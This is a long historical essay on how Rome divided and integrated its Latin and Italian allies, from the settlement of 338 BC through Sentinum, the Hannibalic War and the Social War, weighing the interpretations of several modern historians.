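Tibur and Praeneste are the main difficulty for explaining the settlement by revenue. They were the largest Latin cities after Rome and had a great deal of taxable property, yet Rome left them outside the citizen body. Confiscation made up for only a little of this. The historian Arnold Toynbee estimated that the land Rome seized across Italy came to about one-ninth of what it gained by granting citizenship. Tan, who says that only a fool would explain everything by revenue, accepts that the two cities are exceptions, as are the rich cities of Etruria. Like Salmon, he attributes this to their strength.

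The old colonies are also hard to explain. Setia, Norba and Signia lay beside Roman voting districts, and Ardea lay among them, but Rome did not enrol any of the four. Tan suggests that their plots may have been too small, or their rate of military service too high, for Rome to gain from making the colonists citizens. This is possible, but he has no figures for either, and if both can be chosen afterwards, the theory would fit almost any outcome.

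Tan argues that Rome punished Velitrae severely because its people were already citizens, so each revolt was a fresh betrayal. That may well be right, but it explains the severity by anger or deterrence, not by the tax. At most, the tax shows that the punishment cost Rome little revenue, since Roman colonists took over the exiles' land and could pay in their place.

The bans fit the fiscal theory least well. Allies paid no Roman tax, so Rome earned nothing by stopping a man from Setia from buying a field at Norba. A ban on councils produced no extra soldiers either, but it could protect the existing supply. In 349 BC the Latins had refused to send their troops, and they would have found it harder to refuse together without a council. The fiscal theory can therefore account for the ban on councils, but only if we accept that Rome wanted to prevent joint action.

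### A bargain between leading families

Terrenato, in *The Early Roman Expansion into Italy* (2019), doubts that conquest was the main force behind Roman expansion. He argues that the landed elites of central and southern Italy negotiated a "grand bargain" during the fourth and third centuries BC and pooled their power in a new state. In his view, factions that stretched across several cities mattered more than rivalries between cities, and Rome became a kind of federal capital where families from all over the alliance came to compete and make deals.

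Capua fits Terrenato's theory well, since Rome rewarded the city's horsemen at the expense of their countrymen. But the theory covers half of Italy over two centuries, and Latium in 338 is one of the harder cases for it, because the Senate dictated terms to cities Rome had just defeated.

In *Homo Romanvs natvs in Latio*, Meunier tries to bring that war into the theory. He sees it as a conflict that split networks of related Latin and Roman families, and he looks for signs of divided loyalty among the Roman commanders. In 341 BC Setia and Norba complained that Privernum had attacked them. The consul Gaius Plautius, whose family came from that part of the country, defeated Privernum and took two-thirds of its land. Soon afterwards Setia turned against Rome, and Plautius and his colleague had to resign early. Livy says Rome wanted new consuls in place sooner for such a serious war, but Meunier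 suspects that people feared Plautius would change sides too.

Meunier finds the behaviour of Tiberius Aemilius, consul in 339, just as odd. Aemilius abandoned the siege of Pedum and went home to ask for a triumph, supposedly because he was jealous of his colleague's. But the colleague backed Aemilius against the Senate, and Aemilius later named him dictator. Pedum was only about ten kilometres from Gabii, which later belonged to the Aemilian voting district, so Meunier thinks the family may have had interests nearby.

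Both cases support little more than suspicion. A third case is weaker. Livy reports that Roman and Latin writers agreed that whichever side Titus Manlius commanded would have won the battle in 340. Meunier takes this as a sign that Manlius hesitated over which side to join, but it reads more naturally as praise for a good general.

Meunier describes the outcome as a merger. More than half of the former enemies received the same citizenship as the victors, and the new Roman territory covered almost exactly the land of the old league. The consulship became the highest office for all these citizens. Annius had proposed a single republic of Romans, so Meunier thinks the settlement gave the Latins part of what they had asked for.

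The settlement legally opened Roman offices to Latin families, but it did not guarantee them the half share of power that Annius demands in Livy. Even Tusculum, which had a head start of four decades, had no consul until 322. Rome also set the terms alone, so the Latins had no chance to accept or refuse the settlement, even if it was a concession.

The idea of a bargain between families is also hard to reconcile with the ban on intermarriage, which hurt the families supposedly making the bargain. The theory could still be right if some families gained at the expense of others. If the ban pushed Setia's leading families towards Rome, it would have suited Roman families and their existing friends, while Velitrae's exiled senators would have been the losers. This version is plausible, but it means that the bargain served to divide the Latin elites, at least in the towns that Rome did not absorb.

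### Improvisation

Helm thinks that historians have read too much of the later alliance back into 338 BC. He argues that Rome was not mainly trying to create a lasting system after the Latin War. Organising the captured territory was slow and sometimes difficult, and the crisis of the Second Samnite War pushed Rome to do it properly. Helm describes the earlier phase as "pacification without integration," a phrase Tan quotes.

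Helm developed the argument in his book *Kampf um Mittelitalien* ("The Struggle for Central Italy", 2021). He asks readers to treat each stage as open-ended, because the Romans of 338 did not know that they would win Italy, and their earlier decisions limited what they could do next. In 321 BC a Roman army surrendered to the Samnites at the Caudine Forks, in 315 the Samnites won again at Lautulae, and some of Rome's allies wavered. Helm sees a new beginning after Lautulae, when Rome drew closer to its allies and founded many more colonies.

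The dates support him, since Cales, the Appian Way and the terms for the Hernici all came after 338. If Velleius is right to spread the Campanian grants over several years, even the settlement was partly a series of separate decisions. Improvisation also explains why the statuses were untidy. According to a 2023 review of the book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, the communities that wavered during the Samnite war were largely those with citizenship without the vote, which does not suggest that Rome had worked out that status carefully.

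The same reviewer warns that Helm's division of the century is somewhat circular, since his phases mostly begin and end with famous events. A more basic limitation is that people who improvise still have aims, so the fact that the Senate made its decisions one at a time does not explain why it exiled Velitrae's leaders or what it hoped to gain by banning councils. The bans also look like the least improvised part of the settlement, because Livy presents them as one rule for all the remaining Latins and the three prohibitions fit together.

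In his last chapter, "Einheit durch Zersplitterung" ("unity through fragmentation"), Helm treats the voting districts as the main instrument of integration, because they connected local communities to Rome through many separate networks. Describing the result as fragmented does not commit him to the view that anyone planned it in 338.

### Intention and effect

Much of the division could have come about without Rome intending it. Judging each city separately gave the cities different grievances, even if the senators sincerely cared about what each had done. The roads and voting districts had practical uses of their own, so none of these measures is good evidence that Rome meant to divide the cities.

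The ban on councils is different because it is hard to think of a purpose for it other than dividing the allies. The Latin council had just organised a war against Rome, and the senators probably meant to stop the remaining Latins from organising another. They may only have been abolishing a body that had no work left once the joint army was gone, but they can hardly have overlooked the war. They are much less likely to have had a general doctrine for ruling Italy, since they made so many Latins citizens and let the Hernici keep their league for another thirty years.

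On this view the explanations are mostly compatible. Revenue best explains which cities became Roman, and the strength of Tibur and Praeneste explains why those two did not. Family connections help explain Capua's treatment, and improvisation accounts for much of what Rome added later. Fear of another joint war explains the bans. In the case of Velitrae, Rome was probably simply punishing people it regarded as traitors.

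Two disagreements are harder to settle. Terrenato gives military conquest a much smaller role than the others can accept for Latium. Tan sees citizenship as a form of tribute, while Meunier sees it as a concession to Latin demands. Both could be partly right, since Tan is thinking mainly of farmers who paid the tax and Meunier of families who hoped for office, but the farmers were far more numerous.

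## Did the allies stay divided when Rome was in danger?

Twice in the third century BC, Rome came close enough to disaster for its allies to seriously consider leaving. In 295 it faced four peoples at once, and from 218 to 203 a Carthaginian army under Hannibal was in Italy. These wars can test whether the bans of 338 made it harder for the Latins to act together, but only imperfectly, because most of the communities that had to choose sides had come under Roman control after 338 and on other terms.

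### The coalition of 295 BC

In 295 BC the Samnites, Gauls, Etruscans and Umbrians assembled near Sentinum, across the Apennines from Rome. Earlier that year, a large force of Gauls had surrounded a Roman legion near Clusium in Etruria, and some of Livy's sources claimed that not one man escaped. The consuls Quintus Fabius and Publius Decius crossed the mountains with four legions, a thousand picked Campanian horsemen, and an even larger force of Latins and other allies.

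According to Livy, the four peoples agreed not to share a camp or all fight at the same time. The Gauls and Samnites would face the Romans in the field, and in the middle of the battle the Etruscans and Umbrians would attack the Roman camp. Three deserters brought this plan to Fabius one night, and he rewarded them and sent them back to find out more. The consuls then wrote to Gnaeus Fulvius and Lucius Postumius, who were guarding the approaches to Rome with two other armies, and told them to march to Clusium and destroy as much as they could on the way. When the Etruscans at Sentinum heard about the destruction, they left to protect their own land.

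Livy names only the Etruscans at this point, but he later says that the Romans would have lost if the Etruscans and Umbrians had been present, so he evidently believed that both had gone. The consuls forced a battle while the Etruscans and Umbrians were away and won it, although Decius died. Fulvius then beat a combined force from Perusia and Clusium. About 5,000 Samnites tried to get home through the country of the Paeligni, who had made a treaty with Rome nine years earlier, and Livy reports that the Paeligni killed a thousand of them.

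The diversion worked because each people had its own farms to protect. A victory in Umbria would have helped an Etruscan little if his crops were burning, and Livy mentions no common commander who could have ordered the Etruscans to stay.

In Polybius's simpler account, quoted in Key to Ancient Umbria's *Polybius (ca. 203–120 BC)*, only the Samnites and Gauls make a league and fight at Sentinum. He was writing about Rome's wars with the Gauls, so he may have left the others out. But he wrote more than a century before Livy, and Livy himself complained that some writers had exaggerated the battle beyond belief, giving the enemy a million foot soldiers. The Etruscans and Umbrians may never have joined the army.

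On either account, the Latins and Campanians did not take the chance to leave. Rome had fought both 45 years earlier, and now they helped it against the largest coalition it had yet faced.

### What Hannibal was up against

In 225 BC, when another Gallic army was marching on Etruria, Rome told its allies to send in lists of their men of military age. Polybius recorded the totals to show how bold Hannibal had been to attack such a power seven years later. The last column of the table, based mostly on Livy, shows what happened after Hannibal's victory at Cannae in 216.

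| People | Infantry | Cavalry | After Cannae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romans and Campanians | 250,000 | 23,000 | Capua, Atella and Calatia defected |
| Latins | 80,000 | 5,000 | No city defected |
| Samnites | 70,000 | 7,000 | Many defected, but not the Pentri |
| Iapygians and Messapians, in the southeast | 50,000 | 16,000 | Some defected |
| Lucanians | 30,000 | 3,000 | Many defected |
| Marsi, Marrucini, Frentani and Vestini | 20,000 | 4,000 | No recorded defection |

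Polybius adds the men already under arms, including the Etruscans, Sabines and Umbrians, and reaches a total of more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry. He says Hannibal invaded with fewer than 20,000 men. The lists leave out the Bruttii, in the toe of Italy, and the Greek cities of the south, and nobody could have fielded 770,000 men at once, but they give a sense of the proportions. If every Samnite, Lucanian, Iapygian and Messapian on the lists had joined Hannibal, Rome would have lost 176,000 men, less than a quarter of the total.

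Hannibal therefore had to separate Rome from its allies. Fronda's *Between Rome and Carthage* describes his strategy as a plan to break up the alliance system. He began with his prisoners. Livy reports that after Cannae, as after his earlier victories, Hannibal spoke kindly to the captured allies and sent them home without ransom, but demanded one from the Romans. He wanted the Italians to see him as the enemy of Rome alone.

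Cannae, where at least 50,000 Roman and allied soldiers died in a day, made this offer much more attractive. Livy says the allies had been loyal until then and wavered only because they had lost hope that Roman power would survive. He lists those who defected: Atella, Calatia, the Hirpini, some of the Apulians, all the Samnites except the Pentri, all the Bruttii and Lucanians, almost the whole Greek coast, and the Gauls of northern Italy.

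This list cannot describe the situation in 216. It includes Tarentum, which changed sides in the winter of 213–212, and leaves out Capua, the most important city to join Hannibal. It also includes all the Bruttii, though Livy later tells how one of their towns, Petelia, held out. Fronda studied four regions of the south and found Hannibal's success was limited in each. In Apulia, Campania and the toe of Italy, some cities always stayed with Rome. In the fourth region, southern Lucania and the Greek cities nearby, every major city between Thurii and Tarentum changed sides. But Hannibal only began to win them over in late 213 and early 212, and he never took the citadel of Tarentum.

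### Capua and its neighbours

Campania shows most clearly why Hannibal kept getting only part of a region. Livy thinks just two things stopped Capua from revolting at once: its leading families had married into Roman ones, and 300 of its young nobles were serving with the Roman army in Sicily. Pacuvius Calavius, the city's most powerful man, had children by a daughter of Appius Claudius and had married his own daughter to a Roman.

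The parents of the young cavalrymen persuaded Capua to send envoys to Gaius Terentius Varro, the consul who had survived Cannae. Varro told them that Rome had lost so much that Capua would almost have to take over the war, and he suggested that Campania could raise 30,000 infantry and 4,000 cavalry. On the way home one of the envoys, Vibius Virrius, argued that Capua could now recover the land Rome had taken and could rule Italy once Hannibal had gone back to Africa. The same envoys then went to Hannibal.

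The Capuans got good terms. They were exempt from forced service and kept their own laws and magistrates, and no Carthaginian was to have authority over them. Hannibal also promised them 300 Roman prisoners to exchange for the men in Sicily, and told their senate that Capua would soon be the head of all Italy.

Capua's neighbours had good reason to dislike that idea. Naples kept its gates shut and invited a Roman officer to take charge of its defence. Nuceria held out until its food ran out, and Hannibal burned it. He offered rewards to any of its men who would serve under him, but none accepted. About thirty of its senators asked for shelter at Capua, which turned them away for having resisted Hannibal, so they went to Cumae. The people of Acerrae slipped out at night before he could close his siege lines, and he burned that town too. When the praetor Marcus Claudius Marcellus wanted to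 march to relieve Casilinum, Nola and Acerrae begged him to stay because they feared the Capuans.

Fronda (2002), in *Hannibal and the Italian Cities*, bases his case on this request and on Capua's attempt to seize Cumae without Hannibal's help. He also notes that Naples and Nola had fought against Rome in the Second Samnite War, while Capua had been loyal. In Hannibal's war their loyalties were reversed, but Capua was still on the opposite side from Naples and Nola. Fronda concludes that by winning Capua, Hannibal may have made the other Campanian cities more loyal to Rome.

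A city's legal status at Rome is a poor guide to whether it joined Hannibal. Capua, Atella, Acerrae and Cumae all had citizenship without the vote, but Capua and Atella joined him while Acerrae and Cumae resisted. Naples, which had a treaty with Rome instead, also resisted him. A city's position in Campania seems to have mattered more than its status at Rome.

Nola, however, is a more complicated case than Fronda's short account suggests. Livy says that its senators favoured Rome but its people wanted to open the gates to Hannibal. The senators pretended to agree, told the crowd that they still had to settle the terms, and secretly sent for Marcellus. After driving Hannibal off, Marcellus beheaded more than seventy Nolans for plotting with the enemy. If everyone in Nola had mainly feared Capua, so many people would hardly have wanted to join Capua's new ally. Rivalry with Capua probably explains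 the senators' choice better than the crowd's.

Livy may have exaggerated the split between senators and people, since he says elsewhere that every Italian city was divided in the same way. In the review *Michael P. Fronda, Between Rome and Carthage*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2012) complains that Fronda deals with this claim only in passing. Capua is evidence against the claim, since Calavius was a nobleman and most of the Capuan senate supported the revolt.

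### Rivalry, loyalty, force and numbers

Von Ungern-Sternberg nevertheless finds the main result plausible. Roman rule had suspended the old rivalries without ending them. Once Hannibal's army appeared, former regional powers such as Arpi in Apulia, Capua and later Tarentum joined him, along with their dependants, to regain their old position. Their defection pushed other cities towards Rome.

Similar quarrels went on inside cities. At Compsa, a town of the Hirpini, the Mopsii were the dominant family because Rome favoured them. They fled after Cannae, and their rival Statius Trebius, whose family had lost out under Rome and could gain from the end of Roman control, handed the town to Hannibal.

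In another review, *Michael P. Fronda*, Lomas (2011) calls the argument persuasive but warns that much of the reconstruction is speculative. Fronda himself acknowledges that the evidence for rivalry is best in Campania. Elsewhere he often has to infer rivalry from scattered reports of earlier wars, but almost any two neighbouring cities must have quarrelled at some point in a century. The theory would be easier to test if someone counted the rivals that made the same choice as well as those that chose differently.

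The older explanation is that the allies had become loyal to Rome. Petelia's conduct supports this. When the town asked for help, the Roman Senate replied that it could do nothing and that the Petelians should look after themselves. Some Petelians wanted to join the other Bruttii, but the town decided to hold out, bringing in the harvest and repairing the walls. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks that Fronda underrates a sense of community that had slowly grown among the allies. But the rest of the Bruttii were attacking Petelia together with the Carthaginians, so the town may have been resisting its neighbours as much as standing by Rome. Lomas doubts whether people in the late third century shared a clear idea of "Italy" to which they could be loyal.

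Roman force is a good explanation for Nola's loyalty, since Marcellus had an army inside the walls, but a poor one for the loyalty of Petelia and Nuceria, which resisted Hannibal without a Roman army. Force also worked indirectly through the Latin colonies of Beneventum, Luceria, Venusia and Brundisium. These were strongholds in the middle of the disputed country, so a town near Venusia, for example, could expect the Romans to come back. Von Ungern-Sternberg gives the colonies a decisive role and points out that Hannibal never attacked them.

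Hannibal also had little to offer. The allies already governed themselves, so his promise that a city could keep its own laws gave it almost nothing new, and a city that joined him would need Carthage to protect it from Rome for years. He soon broke his word to Capua. The day after he entered the city, he demanded the arrest of Decius Magius, who had opposed the alliance, and shipped him in chains towards Carthage, although the treaty gave him no authority over Magius.

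Rome's numbers and the rivalries among its allies together best explain Hannibal's difficulties. Rome had so many more men that he needed many cities to revolt within a short time, but the cities distrusted each other, so he struggled to win a whole region at once. The cities he did win became a burden, since each expected him to defend it and few of their soldiers joined his army. The historian Adrian Goldsworthy thought Hannibal's Italian allies lacked a common identity or purpose. Fronda (2010), in *Conclusions*, prefers to say that they had too many "mutually exclusive identities and agendas."

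The quarrel between Capua and its neighbours was older than Roman control of Campania. Once in control, Rome guaranteed the smaller cities' territory, which kept Capua from absorbing Nola or Cumae. Hannibal could not easily make the same guarantee without disappointing Capua.

Rome rewarded and punished the Campanian towns one by one after it recaptured Capua in 211 BC. According to Livy, Rome sold the property of Capua's leading citizens and rented out part of the land. It let the people of Acerrae rebuild their houses. The people of Nuceria had nowhere to live and asked for Atella, so Rome gave it to them and ordered the Atellans to move to Calatia.

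### Two senators from each Latin city

Fear of further defections also led Rome to refuse to let Latins into the Senate in 216. Spurius Carvilius, who proposed admitting them, argued that there were too few senators left and too few citizens to choose from. He also thought the change would tie the Latins more closely to Rome. Each city would have provided two men, subject to the Roman Senate's approval, so even this concession would have dealt with the Latins town by town.

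Fabius Maximus objected to the timing as well as the principle. In Livy's account, he said that no one had ever raised the subject at a worse time, because the allies were already wavering and talk of it would unsettle them further. He may have been right about the danger. An offer made just after Cannae would have looked like weakness, and if the Latins had heard of it and then seen it fail, they would have had a new grievance. A dictator filled the empty seats with Romans instead, starting with former magistrates and ending with men decorated in battle.

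Fabius wanted the matter forgotten, so it is slightly odd that Livy knew who had said what. One of the families involved may have passed the story down. The refusal did Rome no visible harm, since no Latin city joined Hannibal.

### Twelve colonies refuse, 209 BC

In 209 BC the Latins took their most serious joint action since 338, to get out of the war, not to change sides. Rome had been sending soldiers from its beaten armies to serve in Sicily as a punishment, and most of the latest group were Latins and other allies. Livy says that this nearly caused a great rising. At meetings, the allies complained that ten years of levies and war taxes had drained them. They said that a man enlisted by Rome was more lost to his town than one captured by the Carthaginians, because Hannibal sent his allied prisoners home without ransom. His policy was still having an effect seven years after Cannae.

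The people at these meetings also planned to force Rome to consider peace by showing that all its allies were determined to refuse. Livy calls the meetings *concilia*, the same word he used for the common councils that Rome banned in 338. He might mean separate gatherings in each town, but they all shared the same complaint and plan.

Rome had thirty Latin colonies at the time, and the delegates of twelve told the consuls that they had no more men or money to give. The twelve were Ardea, Nepet, Sutrium, Alba, Carseoli, Sora, Suessa, Circeii, Setia, Cales, Narnia and Interamna. The consuls tried to frighten the delegates by calling the refusal a revolt. They reminded them that they were descended from Romans, not Capuans or Tarentines, and told them to go home and consult their towns again. The delegates refused, answering that their senates had nothing to discuss because they had no one left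 to conscript.

Many Roman senators thought that the empire was finished and that the other colonies and allies would follow the twelve. The consuls approached the remaining eighteen colonies privately before summoning their delegates and asking them publicly whether their soldiers were ready. Marcus Sextilius of Fregellae replied for all eighteen that they were, and that the colonies would supply more if Rome needed them. The consuls took the delegates before the Senate and then the popular assembly to receive official thanks. The Senate ordered the consuls not to dismiss, detain or speak to the delegates of the twelve.

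Rome could not force the twelve defiant colonies to obey while Hannibal was in Italy, and negotiating with them would have shown the others that refusal worked. Publicly honouring the eighteen loyal colonies was clever because any that later changed its mind would look like a traitor. Rome did not object to one man speaking for all eighteen, since he spoke in its support.

Geography had probably helped split the colonies before Rome did anything. All twelve that refused were in central Italy, between Narnia in Umbria and Cales in northern Campania. Several of the eighteen that complied were in much more dangerous places. Venusia, Luceria and Brundisium had Hannibal's allies nearby, and Placentia and Cremona lay among the Gauls of the Po valley. Colonists there needed Roman armies to protect them. Geography does not explain everything, because Signia, Norba and Fregellae were also in central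 Italy and complied, while Norba's neighbour Setia refused.

Rome waited five years to punish the twelve. By 204 it had shut Hannibal up in the far south, and some senators pointed out that the disobedient colonies had enjoyed a long holiday from service while the loyal ones wore themselves out. Livy gives the terms of the decree:

- Each colony had to supply twice as many infantry as it had ever sent in one year of the war, and 120 cavalry as well.
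- The recruits had to come from the richest citizens and serve outside Italy.
- Each colony had to pay Rome a yearly property tax of a tenth of one per cent, on an assessment that followed Roman rules.
- Rome would detain the delegates of any colony that refused, and the Senate would not hear them until it obeyed.

The delegates protested that they could hardly have found the old number of men, let alone double. The consuls kept them in Rome and sent the magistrates home to enlist the troops. Livy says enlistment was easy because the colonies had gained so many men of military age during their years of exemption. If that is true, some colonies may have exaggerated their exhaustion in 209, though five years without losses would also have helped them recover. The tax was a new burden, since Latins had paid Rome none before.

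### How many of these allies had been through the settlement of 338?

Rome had brought the Samnites, Lucanians, Bruttii and southern Greeks under control only in the decades after 338, and no source suggests that it banned marriage or trade between their cities. Their failure to unite behind Hannibal is good evidence that allies with separate ties to one strong power may find it hard to combine, but not that the Latin bans worked. The Campanian towns received their status in the years after the Latin War, but the three bans did not apply to them either.

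The refusal of 209 comes closest to a direct test, because five of the colonies that refused were old ones that had probably been under the bans. They joined newer colonies as far away as Cales, which had never shared a council with them before 338.

The strain of fighting Hannibal is a simpler explanation than old resentment for why Setia and Circeii refused to send soldiers in 209. The two Latin leaders of 340 came from these towns, but Livy says they had also persuaded Signia to take up arms, and Signia sent its soldiers in 209. By then, there had also been 130 years of new settlers, wars and marriages.

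The settlement has a better claim to credit for the loyalty of the Latin cities, none of which went over to Hannibal. In Livy's account of a debate at Carthage after Cannae, a critic of the war named Hanno asked whether any Latin community, or any man from Rome's thirty-five tribes, had defected. Hannibal's brother Mago had to admit that none had. The tribes included Lanuvium, Aricia and the other towns that had received full Roman citizenship in 338, but not Capua, whose people had no vote. So the communities that Rome had absorbed most completely stayed loyal, while several with citizenship but no vote defected.

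The comparison is not quite fair, since Hannibal spent years in Campania and only passed through Latium. Most Latin colonies also held land that Rome had taken from their neighbours, and the colonists might have lost their farms if Carthage had won. Lanuvium had fewer reasons of that kind to stay loyal, but by 216 its men had been voting and serving as Romans for more than a century.

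## How did the Italian allies come to fight Rome together in 91 BC?

In the Social War, which began late in 91 BC, a dozen of Rome's Italian allies rebelled at nearly the same time, set up a common government and put about 100,000 men into the field. The allies had never managed this while Hannibal was in Italy. Appian's *Civil Wars* gives the fullest surviving account, but he wrote more than two centuries later. Diodorus Siculus described events of his own lifetime in Book 37 of his world history, but only fragments of the book survive. Livy's account is lost apart from brief ancient summaries, translated in *Livy, Periochae 71-75*.

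### What the allies had come to share

Army service probably did most to bring the allies together. Rome demanded troops from each community separately, but the men campaigned side by side for years. In *State formation and the Social War*, Guy Bradley suggests that the wars against the Cimbri and Teutones, two northern peoples who threatened Italy at the end of the second century BC, helped the allies see themselves as a single confederation.

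Military service also tied the allies to the Romans. During the war, Marius's army met the Marsi, a people from the mountains east of Rome, under their general Quintus Poppaedius Silo. Diodorus writes that men on both sides recognised former hosts, comrades and relatives, put down their weapons and embraced. The two generals also left the ranks and talked about peace and citizenship.

Bradley's larger argument is about state formation, meaning the growth of more complex institutions within each allied community. Towns expanded in the third and second centuries, and inscriptions from then record magistrates, councils and assemblies. Many communities had censors because they needed registers of men and property to meet Rome's demands for troops. Rome had in effect trained its allies to raise, pay and command armies. The argument explains well how the allies were able to fight Rome, but it doesn't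 explain their motives. Several of Bradley's examples come from Umbria, where towns joined the revolt late or not at all.

Some of the old regional leagues may also have survived. Bradley reports that Stéphane Bourdin thinks Rome levied troops through these leagues, so the rebels already had a structure they could use. Bradley is more doubtful, since towns that shared a sanctuary did not necessarily make political decisions together. If Bourdin is right, Rome had never divided these peoples as thoroughly as it divided the Latins.

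The allies also shared grievances. Italians produced goods for export and traded in Africa, Asia Minor and the Aegean island of Delos. Saskia Roselaar argues that by the late second century their lack of citizenship increasingly limited this business (chapter summarised in Cappelletti and Pittia, *L'Italie entre déchirements et réconciliations*, 2024). They could not, for example, become *publicani*, the contractors who collected taxes for the Roman state. Many Italian farmers were working Roman public land, some secretly, and every Roman plan to redistribute it threatened them.

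Roman magistrates abused people of every rank. Diodorus tells of a Latin comedian named Saunio, who was performing in Picenum, on the Adriatic side of Italy. The audience meant to kill him because the Romans enjoyed his act. He saved himself by telling them that he was no Roman and was "subject to the fasces just like you". The fasces were the bundles of rods that a magistrate's attendants carried and used for floggings. His joke about them evidently made sense to both Latins and Picentes.

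### Thirty-four years of refusals

In 125 BC the consul Marcus Fulvius Flaccus proposed offering citizenship to the allies. Some Romans hoped this would stop the allies from obstructing the redistribution of public land, and the Italians were glad to put citizenship ahead of their estates. The Senate sent Flaccus away to command in a war, and the proposal lapsed.

The same year, the Latin colony of Fregellae rebelled. Its delegate had spoken for the eighteen loyal colonies in 209, and thousands of Samnite and Paelignian families had since moved there. Bradley thinks it must have expected help from other Latin cities, but none came, and Rome destroyed the town. This was perhaps the clearest success of Rome's practice of dealing with each ally separately, because Fregellae's neighbours presumably shared many of its complaints and still left it to fight alone. *The Social War*, an older popular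 history, describes the allies of 91 as fearing that the Senate would crush communities one at a time, as it had Fregellae. No surviving ancient writer reports this fear, but Fregellae's destruction can hardly have encouraged another city to rebel alone.

Flaccus returned to the subject as a tribune alongside Gaius Gracchus, and their opponents killed both men in 121. In 95 BC the consuls Lucius Licinius Crassus and Quintus Mucius Scaevola carried the *lex Licinia Mucia*, a law that set up a court to investigate allies who had registered as Romans. Bradley describes the law as an expulsion of Italians from Rome. Cicero, however, defended it as merely stopping non-citizens from acting as citizens, and contrasted it with expelling foreigners from the city, which he thought inhumane. Those prosecuted included Titus Matrinius of Spoletium, a respected Latin whom Marius had made a citizen.

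Asconius, who wrote commentaries on Cicero's speeches in the first century AD, thought this law was the main cause of the war because it alienated the leading men of the Italian peoples. This seems plausible. A prosecution could ruin a rich man from any allied city, so the law gave the people best able to organise a revolt a shared reason to start one. Diodorus may be describing the result when he says that Poppaedius led 10,000 men who feared punishment towards Rome, with swords under their cloaks, to surround the Senate and demand citizenship. A Roman named Gaius Domitius met them on the road and persuaded them to go home and ask politely. The number is hard to believe, but the story at least connects the Marsian leader with a demand for citizenship before the war.

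The last refusal of citizenship came in 91. The tribune Marcus Livius Drusus had promised it to the Italians, according to Appian, as part of a programme that also included new colonies and changes to the Senate and the courts. The Italians wanted citizenship but feared that the colonies would take the public land they were farming. Etruscans and Umbrians came to Rome to protest against the colonies, apparently summoned by the consuls. Drusus was then stabbed in his own house.

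Historians are unsure how much Drusus promised. Catherine Steel, quoted in Key to Umbria, finds it extraordinarily difficult to trace the links between his laws and the war. Julien Dubouloz, in the volume edited by Cappelletti and Pittia, thinks that writers hostile to Drusus may have exaggerated his citizenship bill, which never passed. Diodorus preserves an oath in which Italians swear to share Drusus's friends and enemies and to regard him as their greatest benefactor if they become citizens. An enemy of Drusus might have invented this oath. But Poppaedius had been a guest in Drusus's house, so some negotiation probably took place.

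After Drusus was murdered, the tribune Quintus Varius had a law passed to prosecute anyone who had helped the allies seek citizenship. Appian says the murder and the law persuaded the Italians to go to war. They could no longer expect any Roman politician to risk speaking for them.

### A second Rome at Corfinium

The communities secretly sent envoys to one another, formed a league and exchanged hostages. The hostages were a sensible precaution because distrust had kept the cities apart during Hannibal's war, and a town that made a separate peace with Rome would now be abandoning its sons.

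Rome had no permanent officials in the towns and was slow to notice the allies' plot. When rumours reached the Senate, it sent out men with local connections, and one of them saw a youth being taken from Asculum, in Picenum, to another town. He told Servilius, the Roman commander in the area, who hurried to Asculum and threatened the crowd at a festival. The people concluded that Rome had discovered the plot, and they killed him and then every other Roman in the town. This forced the league into war before it had decided when to begin.

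Even then the rebels sent ambassadors to Rome to complain that they had helped build the empire but did not have Roman citizenship. The Senate replied that it would hear them only if they repented.

Diodorus describes the government the allies set up. Its capital was Corfinium, a town of the Paeligni, which they renamed Italia and equipped with a large forum, a council house, a treasury and stores of food. A senate of 500 ran the war and passed a law that two consuls and twelve generals should take office each year. The first consuls were Poppaedius and a Samnite, Gaius Papius Mutilus. Poppaedius and six generals took the north and west of Italy, and Mutilus and the other six took the south and east.

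Corfinium, as Diodorus describes it, looks like a copy of Rome, and he noticed the resemblance, but Christopher Dart, cited by Bradley, doubts whether the description is accurate. The coins are firmer evidence that the rebels presented themselves as one people. The rebels struck silver coins modelled on the Roman denarius, with the name Italia in Latin or Víteliú in Oscan, the language of the Samnites and many of their neighbours. On some coins the Italian bull tramples the Roman wolf. One issue names the Samnites instead, and sling bullets from Asculum carry either the name of the Italians or that of a particular city, so local loyalties had not disappeared.

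### Who stayed out

Bradley argues that Appian is misleading when he says that all the rebels had been Rome's enemies before. A comparison with the war against Hannibal supports Bradley's objection.

| Community | While Hannibal was in Italy | In the Social War |
|---|---|---|
| Marsi, Marrucini and Vestini | No recorded defection | Rebelled at the start, though Pinna, a Vestine town, stayed with Rome |
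| Picentes | Loyal | Asculum began the fighting |
| Pentri, a Samnite people | Loyal | Rebelled |
| Hirpini | Mostly defected | Rebelled, though a legion of Hirpini fought for Rome |
| Capua | Defected | Loyal |
| Venusia, a Latin colony | Loyal | Rebelled |
| Other Latin colonies | None defected | Loyal |
| Greek cities of the south | Many defected | Stayed out |

Several of the peoples who went to war against Rome in 91 BC had stood by it during Hannibal's invasion, its worst crisis. They had no grudge left from that war, and some may have felt that a century of loyalty had earned them nothing.

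The Latins were Rome's most important allies. According to Livy's summaries, they sent Rome troops, and the rebels had to besiege the Latin colonies of Alba and Aesernia. Coşkun believes that men who held office in Latin towns were already receiving Roman citizenship automatically. If so, the most likely leaders of a revolt had little reason to start one. Many colonists also lived on land taken from the rebels' ancestors. Bradley attributes the revolt of Venusia, another Latin colony, to its position deep in rebel country, far from Roman retaliation, and thinks other Latins may have held back their full support until Rome offered them citizenship.

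He also sees signs that the Senate was worried about the Latins. Early in the war, after mice had gnawed the sacred shields at Lanuvium, the Senate told a consul to restore the temple of Juno Sospita there. Rome had shared her cult with Lanuvium since 338, but Lanuvium's people had also been full Roman citizens since then, so the repairs are weak evidence about the loyalty of the Latin allies.

The rebels forced some towns to join them. In Campania, Mutilus took Nola by treachery and ravaged the country around Nuceria until the frightened towns nearby gave him 10,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry. At Pinna, the Italians brought the townspeople's children up to the walls and threatened to kill them unless the town abandoned Rome. Diodorus says the people refused and watched the children die. Bradley compares the war to a series of small civil wars. This fits Campania and Apulia well, but it fits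 the Marsi and Paeligni less clearly because the sources contain little about divisions among them.

### How Rome broke the coalition

In 90 BC, the first full year of the war, the rebels killed one consul, Publius Rutilius Lupus, defeated the other, Lucius Julius Caesar, and starved Aesernia into surrender. Late that year the Etruscans and Umbrians began to waver, which threatened to surround Rome with enemies. The Senate garrisoned the coast with freed slaves, and Caesar passed a law, the *lex Julia*, that gave citizenship to the allies who had stayed loyal.

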